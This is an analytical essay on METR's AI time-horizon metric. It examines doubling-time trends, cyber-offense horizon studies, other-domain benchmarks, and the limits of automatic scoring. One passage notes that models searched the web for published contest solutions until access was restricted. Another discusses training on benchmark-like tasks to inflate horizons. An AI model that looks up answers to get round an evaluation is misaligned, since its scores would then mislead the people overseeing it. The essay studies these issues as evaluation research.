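Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the post's main example of a distorted level. METR first estimated its horizon at 59 minutes. But it succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, give or take 15 points, which on its own suggests a horizon of more than an hour. It failed every task of two to four hours. METR's smooth curve had to fall early to fit those failures, so it passed below the 95% interval for the observed success rate on tasks of one to two hours.

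The author suspects that the model failed because Anthropic had avoided training it on capture-the-flag tasks, which made up most of the six tasks between two and four hours. In early 2025, AI companies were cautious about cybersecurity skills because attackers could use them too. If so, the zero would mostly be a result of the company's policy and would be weak evidence of how the model handles three-hour tasks in general.

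This may be right, but chance alone could also explain the zero. With a 59-minute horizon and METR's average slope, a model has about a 29% chance of passing a task of just under three hours. It would fail all six such tasks about 13% of the time, if the tasks were independent and it either always passed or always failed each one. Models tend to fail similar tasks together, which makes six failures more likely. They also pass some tasks only occasionally, which makes it less likely that every run fails.

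One commenter who looked at the charts for other models thought their performance might also drop off on tasks longer than two hours. If so, caution at Anthropic can't be the whole explanation. Another commenter gave even odds that the main cause was instead that people solving longer tasks take mental steps that leave little trace in the text models learn from. A better test, which the post doesn't include, would compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with equally capable models from other companies, both on cybersecurity tasks and on other tasks of the same length.

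Whatever the cause, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's zero on the six tasks probably made only a modest difference to its horizon. A model with a 29% chance on each task would pass about two of them. At seven tasks per doubling of the horizon, two passes would have put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at about 72 minutes. METR's estimate for the model hardly changed on TH1.1. GPT-5's rose by more than half, so larger shifts do happen, but they are far smaller than the difference between a one-hour horizon and a one-day horizon.

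In early 2025, cybersecurity tasks may have lowered measured horizons rather than raised them. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025) found much lower horizons on cybersecurity tasks alone than METR had found on its suite, though its author suspects that contest solve times explain much of the gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results also suggest that these tasks lowered horizons. If later models learned to do them, horizons would have risen faster than the models' general ability, which would distort the trend as well as the level.

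### The effect on the trend

An error in a model's measured horizon affects forecasts much less than an error in how fast horizons grow. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a measured horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons double every 218 days, a model with a one-month horizon arrives about 4.8 years after o1. That date moves back by 0.6 years if o1's true horizon was half as long, and by 4.8 years if horizons take twice as long to double.

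*How to game the METR plot* claims that METR's method produces an exponential trend almost automatically. It still found a steady exponential when it used only each model's overall success rate and assumed the same slope for every model. Commenters replied that the trend also depends on when models solve more tasks, so if scores had stopped rising for a year, the horizon would have stopped rising too.

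The shape of the curve doesn't seem to explain the trend either. A METR employee, speaking personally, replaced the logistic curve with a deliberately crude straight line and still found exponential growth. Another commenter had estimated success around each task length separately, without assuming a curve, and got a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals. The author largely accepted this and said the choice of topics was the riskier problem.

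The METR employee gave two main reasons for the exponential trend. The tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of the time they take humans, and models' average scores have risen at a fairly steady rate. Small differences in score therefore become large differences in time horizon. One commenter gave overall scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on TH1 was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. Tasks from one field can easily account for a few points of score, and so for much of the apparent progress from one model to the next.

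Claude Opus 4.5 may be an example. On METR's chart it seemed to arrive about four and a half months ahead of schedule. A commenter compared its success rates at each task length with the earlier trend, judging by eye. The model was about a month ahead on tasks of two to four hours, roughly on trend on tasks of four to eight hours, and about three months ahead on tasks of eight to sixteen hours. The commenter concluded that the model was only one or two months early, and that the curve fitting had produced much of the rest.

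The author also suspected that human time predicts difficulty well only among the very short SWAA tasks. When a commenter removed these, success fell with task length at almost the same rate as before, but length explained 51% of the variation between tasks instead of 83%. Another commenter pointed out that a narrower range of lengths lowers this figure even when the relationship is sound. Still, about half of the variation among the longer tasks comes from something other than length, which may include the task's field.

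People who defend the trend usually cite the six years it covers. A commenter argued that today's horizons don't rest only on a handful of tasks, because they continue a pattern that began in 2019 and also appears in other datasets. Thomas Kwa makes a similar argument in a reply to critics, which METR (2026) published a month after the post. He considers the paper's most important numbers to be the long-run doubling time and the date it implies for a one-month horizon, and thinks any single model's horizon matters much less. But he agrees that the suite had become too small, because it lacked tasks of two hours or more for testing future models.

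Six years of data are good evidence that horizons have grown exponentially. They are weaker evidence on whether growth sped up in 2024 and 2025, because only the longer tasks can show that. METR ran into this problem with the first version of its chart, which it described in a discussion of *Notes on the long tasks METR paper*. That version used only HCAST tasks and a few models released within six months of each other, and extending its trend by one year gave a horizon of anywhere between 30 minutes and two years. METR narrowed this range by testing older models on the SWAA tasks, but those tasks can't distinguish between two models from 2025.

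Results on other data help more, because they don't depend on HCAST's topics. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to six models' results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects. Horizons again grew exponentially, doubling about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The benchmark's time estimates were probably too short for easy tasks, which would make weak models look worse and growth look faster. The 70-day figure may therefore be wrong, but growth was still rapid on a benchmark with no capture-the-flag tasks. However, SWE-bench Verified is an industry standard, which makes it an obvious target for training.

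METR's wider study also found exponential growth in other fields, but this is not fully independent evidence. Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage. For these, METR assumed the average slope from its original suite and calculated the horizon from the percentage, much as the post had done. One commenter worried that if this method finds exponential progress on almost any benchmark, the finding may not mean much. Someone on METR's side replied that the method doesn't always work. Many benchmarks cover too narrow a range of task lengths, and in some, task length hardly predicts whether models succeed. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28.

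In the original paper's sensitivity analysis, Kwa and colleagues varied the tasks, the runs, the models, the weights and the human times, each 10,000 times, and recorded when the trend would reach a one-month horizon. The 80% interval for that date was about two years wide, and a doubling time much longer than eight months was unlikely. But, like METR's other intervals, this one doesn't account for a different mix of fields. The paper lists a check without the RE-Bench tasks, but none without the cybersecurity tasks. Refitting the trend without the cybersecurity tasks would address the post's objection directly.

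### Training on similar tasks

METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers can't train on them, but a company can prepare a model for them without having them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many tasks, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces whatever worked. A company could use any task that a program can score. Kwa says that to avoid overestimating real-world performance at all, METR would have to write scorable tasks that are more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, and he thinks that would be hard.

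METR's results do show large gains in the fields the post names. Kwa and colleagues found that newer models did better than earlier ones such as GPT-4, especially at training machine-learning models, analysing compiled programs and capture-the-flag tasks. Targeted training would produce these gains, but so would a general improvement in models as agents.

To find out what had changed, METR had contractors read the models' runs in these fields and in two other groups of tasks. The newer models recovered better from mistakes, used their tools more competently and reasoned more accurately. In a separate sample of failed runs from across the suite, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 runs, and o1 did so in 2 of 32. Avoiding this helps with nearly any long task, so at least part of the improvement seems to be general. It may still have come from training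 on contests, but if so, that training also improved skills that are useful elsewhere.

METR also tested three models on real, recent issues from its own software, which the models could not have seen in training. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 did about as well as their results on METR's tasks would predict, given how long the issues took outside contractors. If their benchmark scores had depended mainly on practice with similar tasks, they should have done worse on these issues. But there were only five issues, all in software, and the models predate the 2025 growth that the post is about.

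The kind of training matters for forecasts too. Kwa and colleagues thought that the faster growth since 2024 might come from training models to act as agents. They wrote that this could be a one-time gain if companies had made the easiest improvements first, although they expected such training to speed up the trend overall. A gain limited to contest-like tasks would probably end sooner on METR's chart than in the rest of the economy, because METR would run out of tasks to measure while other work had barely changed.

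To separate these possibilities, a developer could train one of two copies of a model on capture-the-flag and machine-learning exercises, then test both on METR's suite and on long tasks from unrelated fields. If the trained copy did better only on METR's suite, the post would be right about what such training does. The post reports no such experiment. Its claim that companies could raise their models' horizons this way is convincing, given how few tasks there were, but it doesn't show how much of the growth in 2025 came from such training.

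## Time horizons measured in one domain at a time

If cybersecurity tasks explain much of the growth on METR's chart, horizons should grow even faster on a suite of only cybersecurity tasks. Sean Peters, a software engineer, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have each measured horizons on such a suite. METR has also applied its method to contest mathematics, science questions, computer use, driving and video. These results show how far the horizons on METR's chart, and their doubling time, hold in other fields.

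### Two measurements of offensive cybersecurity

Peters published his first results in July 2025 as *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*. He followed METR's method with nine models, released between 2019 and June 2025, and 552 tasks from five datasets.

| Dataset | Tasks | Human time | Content | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single terminal commands or parts of them | Peters's estimates |
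| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | Turning a written request into a command | Estimates made with AI help |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | Capture-the-flag tasks for beginners | Estimates made with AI help |
| NYUCTF | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | University capture-the-flag contests | Estimates made with AI help |
| CyBench | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | International capture-the-flag contests | Time of the first team to solve each task |

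The best models had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every five months. Peters compared the six minutes with about an hour on METR's suite, a tenfold gap. He and METR both tested OpenAI's o3, and METR first estimated its horizon at 94 minutes, so the gap for that model was closer to fifteenfold.

Much of that gap probably comes from the human times. *Cybench* (2024) lists how long the first team took to solve each task in the original contest, such as two minutes for Loot Stash and just over six hours for Flecks of Gold. These are the fastest times of strong teams, while METR averages the times of hired professionals. Peters used the *Cybench* times as reference points when he estimated times for the other contest tasks, so any bias in them probably spread to all 190. When a reader raised this, Peters agreed it could be a significant reason for his low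 horizons. Some of the recorded times could be too long, though, because if a team worked through several problems in turn, its time for a later one would include the time spent on the earlier ones.

Peters's test conditions may also have lowered the horizon. Each model had one attempt per task and could take only 15 or 25 actions on a contest task before it failed. The smaller o4-mini came out slightly ahead of o3, which Peters attributed to chance after he found no fault in the logs. Other factors may have raised the horizon. Models had probably seen many of the tasks in training, and several searched the web for published solutions until he restricted their access.

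Peters suspected that part of the gap was real. An attacker often has to explore for a long time with little feedback, and one wrong step can ruin the whole attack, whereas a programmer can usually see an error message and try again. His data couldn't separate this from the effect of the human times.

By the end of 2025, Peters was planning a larger study with Jack Payne. In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), he acknowledged that all his evidence on longer tasks came from contests. He proposed adding two benchmarks of real software vulnerabilities, running each task several times, and getting time estimates from a security professional. Models were also improving quickly outside contests. On CVE-Bench, one of the two proposed benchmarks, the success rate OpenAI reported for its models rose from 40% to 80% between August and November 2025.

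The larger study came from Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit. Peters says in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the nonprofit grew out of the grants for this work. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that the study covered seven benchmarks, including all five from the first study. Ten offensive-security professionals helped calibrate the human times for 291 tasks. The 50% horizon was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The doubling time was 9.8 months for models since 2019 and 5.7 months for models since 2024. The two newest models were above both trend lines.

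Real progress explains only part of the rise from six minutes to three hours. If horizons doubled every 5.7 months, a horizon of 3.1 hours in February 2026 implies about 70 minutes in June 2025. The true figure on the new suite was probably lower, since the newest models were above the trend, but it would have to be less than a tenth of that to match the six minutes Peters first reported. The new human times, tasks and test conditions must account for most of the gap between six minutes and 70.

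The long-run doubling time changed almost as much, from five months to nearly ten, because of the estimates for the oldest models. A trend that doubles every five months and reaches six minutes in June 2025 starts at a few hundredths of a second in late 2019. None of Peters's tasks was short enough to measure such a horizon. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported that GPT-2's horizon in the new study was about 30 seconds. Growing from 30 seconds to three hours takes eight and a half doublings, while the first trend requires more than thirteen. So even the growth rate, usually the more reliable of the two numbers, can depend on how a researcher handles the oldest models.

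### The UK government's cyber horizons

AISI tests models on a private set of self-contained cybersecurity tasks, such as analysing a compiled program or breaking into a website. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the 50% horizon on these tasks rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The mid-2025 figure is far above Peters's six minutes for the same period and close to METR's figures. AISI gave roughly eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time. It relied on experts' estimates of how long the tasks would take.

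In later work AISI focused on 80% horizons, which are much shorter than 50% ones. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task. By then AISI had timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest.

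AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The February estimate covers only models released since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The trend in the November report began in early 2023, so some of the apparent speedup may come from the later starting point. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

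Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but the suite was too easy to show by how much. Its longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate horizons. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

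AISI has harder tests, called cyber ranges, in which the agent starts with access to a simulated company network and attacks it without facing active defenders. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. These results suggest that the high scores on separate tasks extend to longer chains of tasks, at least against undefended targets. AISI doesn't calculate horizons from the ranges because it has only two.

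### How the cyber horizons compare with METR's

The table compares each cyber horizon with METR's for the same model or period. METR's 80% figure comes from dividing its 50% horizons for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by four to six, the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons.

| Models | Cyber suite | Success rate | Cyber horizon | METR's mixed suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and others, mid-2025 | Peters | 50% | 6 minutes | 1.5 to 2 hours |
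| Best models, mid-2025 | AISI | 50% | Over an hour | 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | 80% | 16 minutes | About 20 to 40 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Lyptus Research | 50% | 3.2 hours | About 12 hours |

METR's time horizons are at most about four times as long as the cyber horizons, except those in Peters's first study. Token limits could explain most of this gap. Lyptus Research gave each model two million tokens per task, whereas METR says it gave models enough computation on its own suite for their performance to level off. When Lyptus allowed GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. AISI has also found that raising the token limit lengthens the horizons it measures. A horizon measured under a token limit therefore shows what a model can do within that limit.

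Growth was slower on the cyber suites in each comparison. Before Mythos Preview, AISI's 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI fitted METR's published 80% horizons over a similar period and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. At 50% success, Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months for models since 2024, while METR's January 2026 figure was about three months (89 days). Over the full period since 2019, Lyptus found 9.8 months and METR found six and a half. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that METR's full-period figure is almost the same for both versions of its suite.

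This counts against the simplest form of the criticism in *How to game the METR plot*. If rapid progress on cybersecurity had been pulling up an otherwise slower trend, the cyber suites should have shown faster growth than METR's. But the token limits weaken the comparison. AISI notes that recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so a fixed limit holds back the newest models more and makes growth look slower. The groups also differ in how they chose models, how many human completion times they measured and how long their longest tasks are. Given these differences, a half-month gap between doubling times is too small to mean much.

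### Nine existing benchmarks

In July 2025, METR looked well beyond security by converting published scores from nine existing benchmarks into time horizons, without rerunning most of the tests. This required two changes to the method.

The first was a correction for guessing. On a multiple-choice test a model gets some questions right without knowing anything, which would inflate its horizon. METR therefore added a term for chance to its curve. In the usual form of this correction, the probability of success is

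p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

where c is the chance of guessing correctly and t, h and β are again the human time, the horizon and the slope. For a question with four options, c is one quarter. When the human time equals the horizon, the predicted score is then 62.5%. A raw score of 50% would mean that the model really solved only a third of such questions. For questions without options c is zero, and for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it is one in a thousand.

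The second change was to how METR calculated human times. For its original suite, METR ignored most failed human attempts. In the wider study, where it had data on how often people fail, it used the total time that people chosen at random would spend until one succeeded. People fail about 28% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer, so METR lengthened all its task times by 38%.

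This correction has a large effect on hard contest questions. The AIME gives contestants three hours for 15 questions. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, or about 24 minutes. It also assumed that a good contestant has a one in ten chance of solving the last question. Ten attempts of 24 minutes take four hours, so that question counts as a four-hour task, longer than the whole exam. A horizon of a few hours in contest mathematics can therefore mean that a model solves short questions that most people get wrong.

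The results fell into several groups.

| Field | Benchmarks | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and contest programming | METR's suite, LiveCodeBench | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Contest mathematics | MATH, Mock AIME | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar to the fields above |
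| Driving | Reports from Tesla drivers | No single figure | About 20 months |
| Video | Video-MME, CG-Bench | No meaningful horizon | None |

Exponential growth was the finding that carried over best to other fields. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. Its own task suite was in the middle of the first group for both time horizon and growth rate, so the doubling time it had measured was not peculiar to the tasks it had written.

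But the first group is narrower than its variety of subjects suggests. Contest mathematics, contest programming and science examinations all consist of short, self-contained questions with known answers. Their agreement with METR's suite is evidence that horizons grow quickly on that kind of task, whatever the subject, but much weaker evidence about projects that take weeks. Some of the horizons are also longer than any question in the benchmark takes. METR estimated LiveCodeBench's times from how long Thomas Kwa had spent on practice problems for job interviews. The hardest came to no more than 80 minutes, so any longer horizon on that benchmark is an extrapolation.

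The growth rates are less certain than the general pattern. Where a benchmark published only overall scores, METR had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It checked this method against four more detailed datasets. On METR's own suite, the resulting horizons were usually within 25% of the original ones, but on mathematics, science questions and contest programming, the method gave a steeper growth trend. The reasons differed, and missing data on early 2024 models probably explains the mathematics result. METR lacked results on individual tasks for both computer-use benchmarks, so growth there may have been slower than it appears.

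### Shorter horizons for computer use and slower growth in driving

In early 2025, the best models could write a program that would take a person an hour, but often couldn't change a setting in a spreadsheet. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* points out that OSWorld's tasks take people a median of about 112 seconds, and that the best systems of the time completed little more than 40% of them. It also notes that models can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read, so time horizons in other domains can be shorter or longer than in programming.

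When horizons in two fields grow at the same rate, the field with the shorter horizon trails the other by a fixed amount of time. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use would reach the software horizon of early 2025 a little less than two years later, which is how METR described the lag. At that rate, a two-minute horizon in March 2025 would have passed half an hour by July 2026. This is an extrapolation, however, and the 2025 levels are weak evidence of what current models can do with a mouse and a screen.

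The short horizon may partly reflect inaccurate clicking. OSWorld reports that agents clicked in the wrong place in more than three quarters of the 550 failures it examined. Suppose each of an agent's actions replaces ten seconds of human work, one action in ten is wrong, and any mistake ruins the task. The agent has an even chance of getting through about six and a half actions, or a little over a minute of work. If only one action in a hundred is wrong, it can get through 69 actions, or about eleven and a half minutes. Its horizon rises about tenfold although its planning hasn't changed. Poor clicking can't be the whole explanation, though, because horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read the structure of a web page as text.

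Driving improved much more slowly. METR used drivers' reports on Tesla's driver-assistance system, and counted an hour of driving without the human taking over as success on a one-hour task. If the risk of failure is constant, the 50% horizon is the average time between interventions multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. That horizon doubled every 20 months. In two years it would grow 2.3-fold, while a horizon that doubles every four months would grow 64-fold, so a gap between two such fields keeps widening. But drivers may switch the system on only where they trust it, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. Tesla's slow trend may therefore not be typical of automated driving.

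More recent evidence still shows large differences between domains. In January 2026, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the physical world at only about two minutes, while its software horizon was around two hours. In September 2026, METR still reported on its main time-horizons page that it had found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different absolute levels.

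METR had little data on fields where AI is weak. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out. People also tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which biases the sample towards fields that are about to improve. Computer use was METR's only example of a field with a short but rapidly growing horizon, so METR could not tell whether other fields where AI is weak would catch up in the same way or stall.

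### Where length doesn't predict success

METR found almost no relationship between the length of a video and models' success at answering questions about it. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for those of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, its success rate would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. A chart could show this as a time horizon of more than 16 hours, even though the model would not have done anything like 16 hours of work.

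METR considered whether long stretches of irrelevant footage were hiding a relationship between video length and difficulty. CG-Bench, another set of video questions, marks the parts of each video needed to answer each question. METR ran a small model, GPT-4o mini, on all 3,000 questions. Its success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, but the confidence interval included zero.

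METR's explanation is that longer videos don't require more steps. A question about an hour of film may depend on noticing two or three moments. In a long programming task, each part has to work with the others, so longer tasks usually have more chances to fail. Video length is also a poor stand-in for the time a person needs to answer, since people can skip through the video. Measured human times might be more predictive than video length, but METR couldn't find any for these questions.

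Price was also a poor guide to difficulty in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from freelance programming jobs, where higher-paid tasks were not significantly harder for o1. METR had expected price to track how many hours engineers needed for work so similar to its own tasks. In January 2026, Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why it hadn't.

Human time can also become a weaker predictor of success as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, human time appeared to predict failure well for GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a model does almost as well on long questions as on short ones, there is no clear length at which its success rate falls to 50%. On LiveCodeBench, by contrast, success fell much more steeply with human time than on METR's suite. METR suspects that the hard problems there are harder for reasons other than length.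 Human time can therefore predict success well in a field even if it isn't what makes the tasks difficult.

### Machine-learning problems with estimated human times

*WeirdML Time Horizons* extends the comparison to February 2026 using WeirdML, a set of 17 unusual machine-learning problems. In one, the model submits a program that learns from a thousand examples to identify which of five shapes is hidden among 512 points, many of them noise. The program must finish within two minutes, and the score is the share of new examples it gets right. The benchmark's author treated each of five score levels, from 25% to 95%, as a separate task.

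The author couldn't afford to time people on these problems, so four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would take without AI help. By those estimates, the horizon doubled every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8). It rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to almost 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | WeirdML | METR's suite | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023 versions) | 24 minutes | 3.5 minutes | About 7 |
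| GPT-5 | 14.5 hours | 3 hours 34 minutes | About 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.7 hours | About 12 hours | About 3 |

The horizons in hours depend almost entirely on the four models' estimates of human time, which sometimes differed more than tenfold. The author also estimated times for three problems before seeing the models' answers, and these were a third as long at the easiest score level and an eighth as long at the hardest. Scaling all the times to match the author's estimates brought the horizons close to METR's, which the author considered probably a coincidence, and lengthened the doubling time only to 5.7 months. The rapid growth therefore depends much less on the human times than the 38-hour figure does.

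Equal human times did not mean equal difficulty for AI. When the author fitted GPT-5's results separately at low and high score levels, its horizon was shorter at the high levels, and the difference grew after the author corrected the times. This may be because a low score can take a person hours of routine programming, which a model does easily, while a high score can take one good idea and very little code. The human time estimates may also partly reflect what is hard for AI, because the models that made them saw programs that other models had written for each score level. That would make human time look like a better predictor of AI performance than it is.

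### Can length measure difficulty at all?

Some critics think these problems make the vertical axis of METR's chart meaningless. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and Ernest Davis praise METR's tasks but object to measuring their difficulty in human time. How long a person takes to answer a question depends on the complexity of the reasoning, the person's knowledge and experience, the tools at hand and much else, and they see no reason why a model's 50% success rate should track all of these together. They argue that one could probably assemble two sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, with GPT-4 scoring 50% on both, which would make its four-minute horizon arbitrary.

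Measurements in other fields largely support this claim for work in general. The two imagined sets differ fortyfold in human time, and METR found a gap at least that large between software and computer use, so no single number of hours describes a model across both. For video and freelance jobs, the quantities that seemed likely to stand for human time didn't predict success at all.

Within a given set of tasks, though, researchers can test the objection. If human time were arbitrary, success rates would not fall steadily as tasks got longer, but they do on METR's suite, LiveCodeBench and the practice version of the AIME, with a similar slope for weak and strong models. Differences in people's speed and in the kinds of task don't hide the relationship on these three benchmarks.

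An error in the hours need not spoil the growth trend within a field, so Marcus and Davis go too far when they also conclude that a chart with such an axis cannot support predictions. Correcting WeirdML's human times, for example, changed its horizons far more than its doubling time. Marcus and Davis are right, however, that the chart can't show which particular tasks a model will fail, or when it will learn to do one of them.

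Their best example is songwriting, and they ask where it should go on the chart. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade. The average of those two times would be a poor measure of how hard it is to write a good song. METR accepts that the metric doesn't suit every kind of task, and it recommends reporting a plain success rate where longer tasks aren't harder for models. For songwriting, even a success rate would require someone to decide which songs count as successes.

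## Automatic scoring and tidy instructions

METR uses a program to check whether an agent has passed each task in its suite. This affects which tasks METR can include, how it writes the instructions and what counts as success. Songwriting is hard to place on METR's chart because no program can distinguish a good song from a bad one, and much of a programmer's work has the same problem.

### What a scoring program rules out

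A scoring program can check only what its author anticipated. In METR's data-conversion task, for example, a program can run the agent's script on new files and compare the output with the correct answer. This works only if the instructions specify where to save the script and how to format the output. They also have to include the whole goal, because otherwise an agent could make a sensible guess about a missing requirement and fail.

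If the task were to decide whether a company should convert its files at all, there would be no correct answer to compare with. For the same reason, automatically scored benchmarks leave out work whose quality takes judgement. METR's *Research Update* (2025), which compares grading by tests with grading by people, gives documentation as an example. Because documentation is ordinary prose, it is hard to write a test for whether it is good.

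Even a task that stays in the suite can lose the part that needed judgement. Kwa and colleagues give the example of training a good small language model to meet stated accuracy targets. A model could meet them and still be useless because it took a minute to produce each word fragment. A program that checked only accuracy would pass this model, though a colleague would notice the problem at once.

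Human graders could grade such tasks, but they are slow and don't always agree. Kwa and colleagues had people grade solutions to the handful of issues from METR's own software. The software's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, took an average of 3.5 minutes per solution, and their scores correlated at about 0.9. Outside contractors took eight minutes, and their scores correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6. Even at 3.5 minutes per solution, grading six runs of all 228 tasks in TH1.1 would take about 80 hours per model, and solutions to the longest tasks would take longer to read.

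The paper lists five systematic differences between METR's tasks and real work, starting with automatic scoring. Automatic scoring restricts the form of a solution, which makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. The other four differences are that few tasks depend on using a scarce resource well, and that the tasks lack other agents, costly mistakes and changing environments. METR included few tasks with costly mistakes partly because they would make human completion times more expensive to collect.

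With enough effort, a benchmark designer could fix most of these while keeping automatic scoring. For instance, a program can simulate a competitor or limit the number of attempts. Writing one that judges whether a project was worth doing is much harder. Lee adds that people at work often don't know at first what needs doing, change their goals, and disagree afterwards about whether the result was good. He expects this to matter more as tasks grow to weeks or months, so the abilities that benchmarks measure may increasingly differ from the ones people care about.

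### The messiness score

To see how much such differences matter, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 yes-or-no properties called messiness factors. Some are in the list above, such as a limited resource or a changing environment. Others include whether the task comes from real life without being simplified, whether the agent has to seek out information, and whether the agent has no ready way to check its answer. A task's messiness score is the number of factors that apply to it.

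The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

The researchers then compared agents' success on each HCAST task with the success its length would predict. Each additional point of messiness lowered success by about 8 percentage points, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length didn't explain. Near a 50% success rate, METR's average slope implies that doubling a task's length lowers success by roughly 16 percentage points, about as much as two extra points of messiness. Two extra points would therefore cut a time horizon roughly in half.

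Judging from the transcripts, one reason may be that agents tended to assume they already knew how to do a task. In one task, the instructions mentioned a file that explained how to use an unfamiliar interface, but agents typically guessed at the commands and opened the file only after getting an error.

Messiness had a much smaller effect on the trend. Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into messier and tidier groups and tracked success rates from January 2023 to May 2025. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both groups, and progress on the messier group showed no sign of levelling off.

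This is good evidence that progress extended beyond the tidiest tasks in the suite, but much weaker evidence about really messy work, because even the messier group had no task above the middle of the scale. If the 8-point penalty held across the whole scale, going from the average task to a research paper would lower the success rate by 47 to 96 percentage points, which could bring it close to zero. METR has no tasks in that range, so its results can't show whether the penalty holds there or whether progress is as fast. Longer tasks also tended to be messier, so a comparison of tasks under an hour leaves out many of the messiest.

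The comparison also reveals little about the effect of automatic scoring, because programs scored the tasks in both groups. Agents could be improving more slowly on work that only a person can judge, and these results would not show it.

Equal gains in percentage points can also mean different growth in time horizons. Suppose success rises from 40% to 80% on tidy tasks and from 5% to 45% on messy ones. With METR's average slope, the time horizon would double about three times on the tidy tasks and between four and five times on the messy ones, so progress would be faster on the messy tasks. With other starting points, it could be slower.

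The size of the penalty is also uncertain. The researchers chose factors they expected to make tasks harder for the models of the time, so the score may overstate the effect of messiness in general and may fit later models less well.

Such effects are hard to predict. In a small experiment on a single task, changes that made the work harder for people made it easier for an agent. The task was to find a fact in a folder of documents. Kwa and colleagues gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the instruction about which report to look in. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely and found the report more often.

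### Passing the tests and being accepted

A more direct way to study automatic scoring is to have people grade work that a program has already graded. METR has done this twice, for work on open-source software projects.

The first comparison, from August 2025, used 18 issues from two large projects: 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. METR chose issues for which the original programmer had written tests and hid those tests from the agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

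The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 points. This fits the model's one-hour time horizon fairly well, so the issues were probably not unusually hard. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 solutions, one per issue, and judged that the project could accept none of them without substantial further work. The table shows how often they found each kind of problem.

| Problem | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed |
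|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
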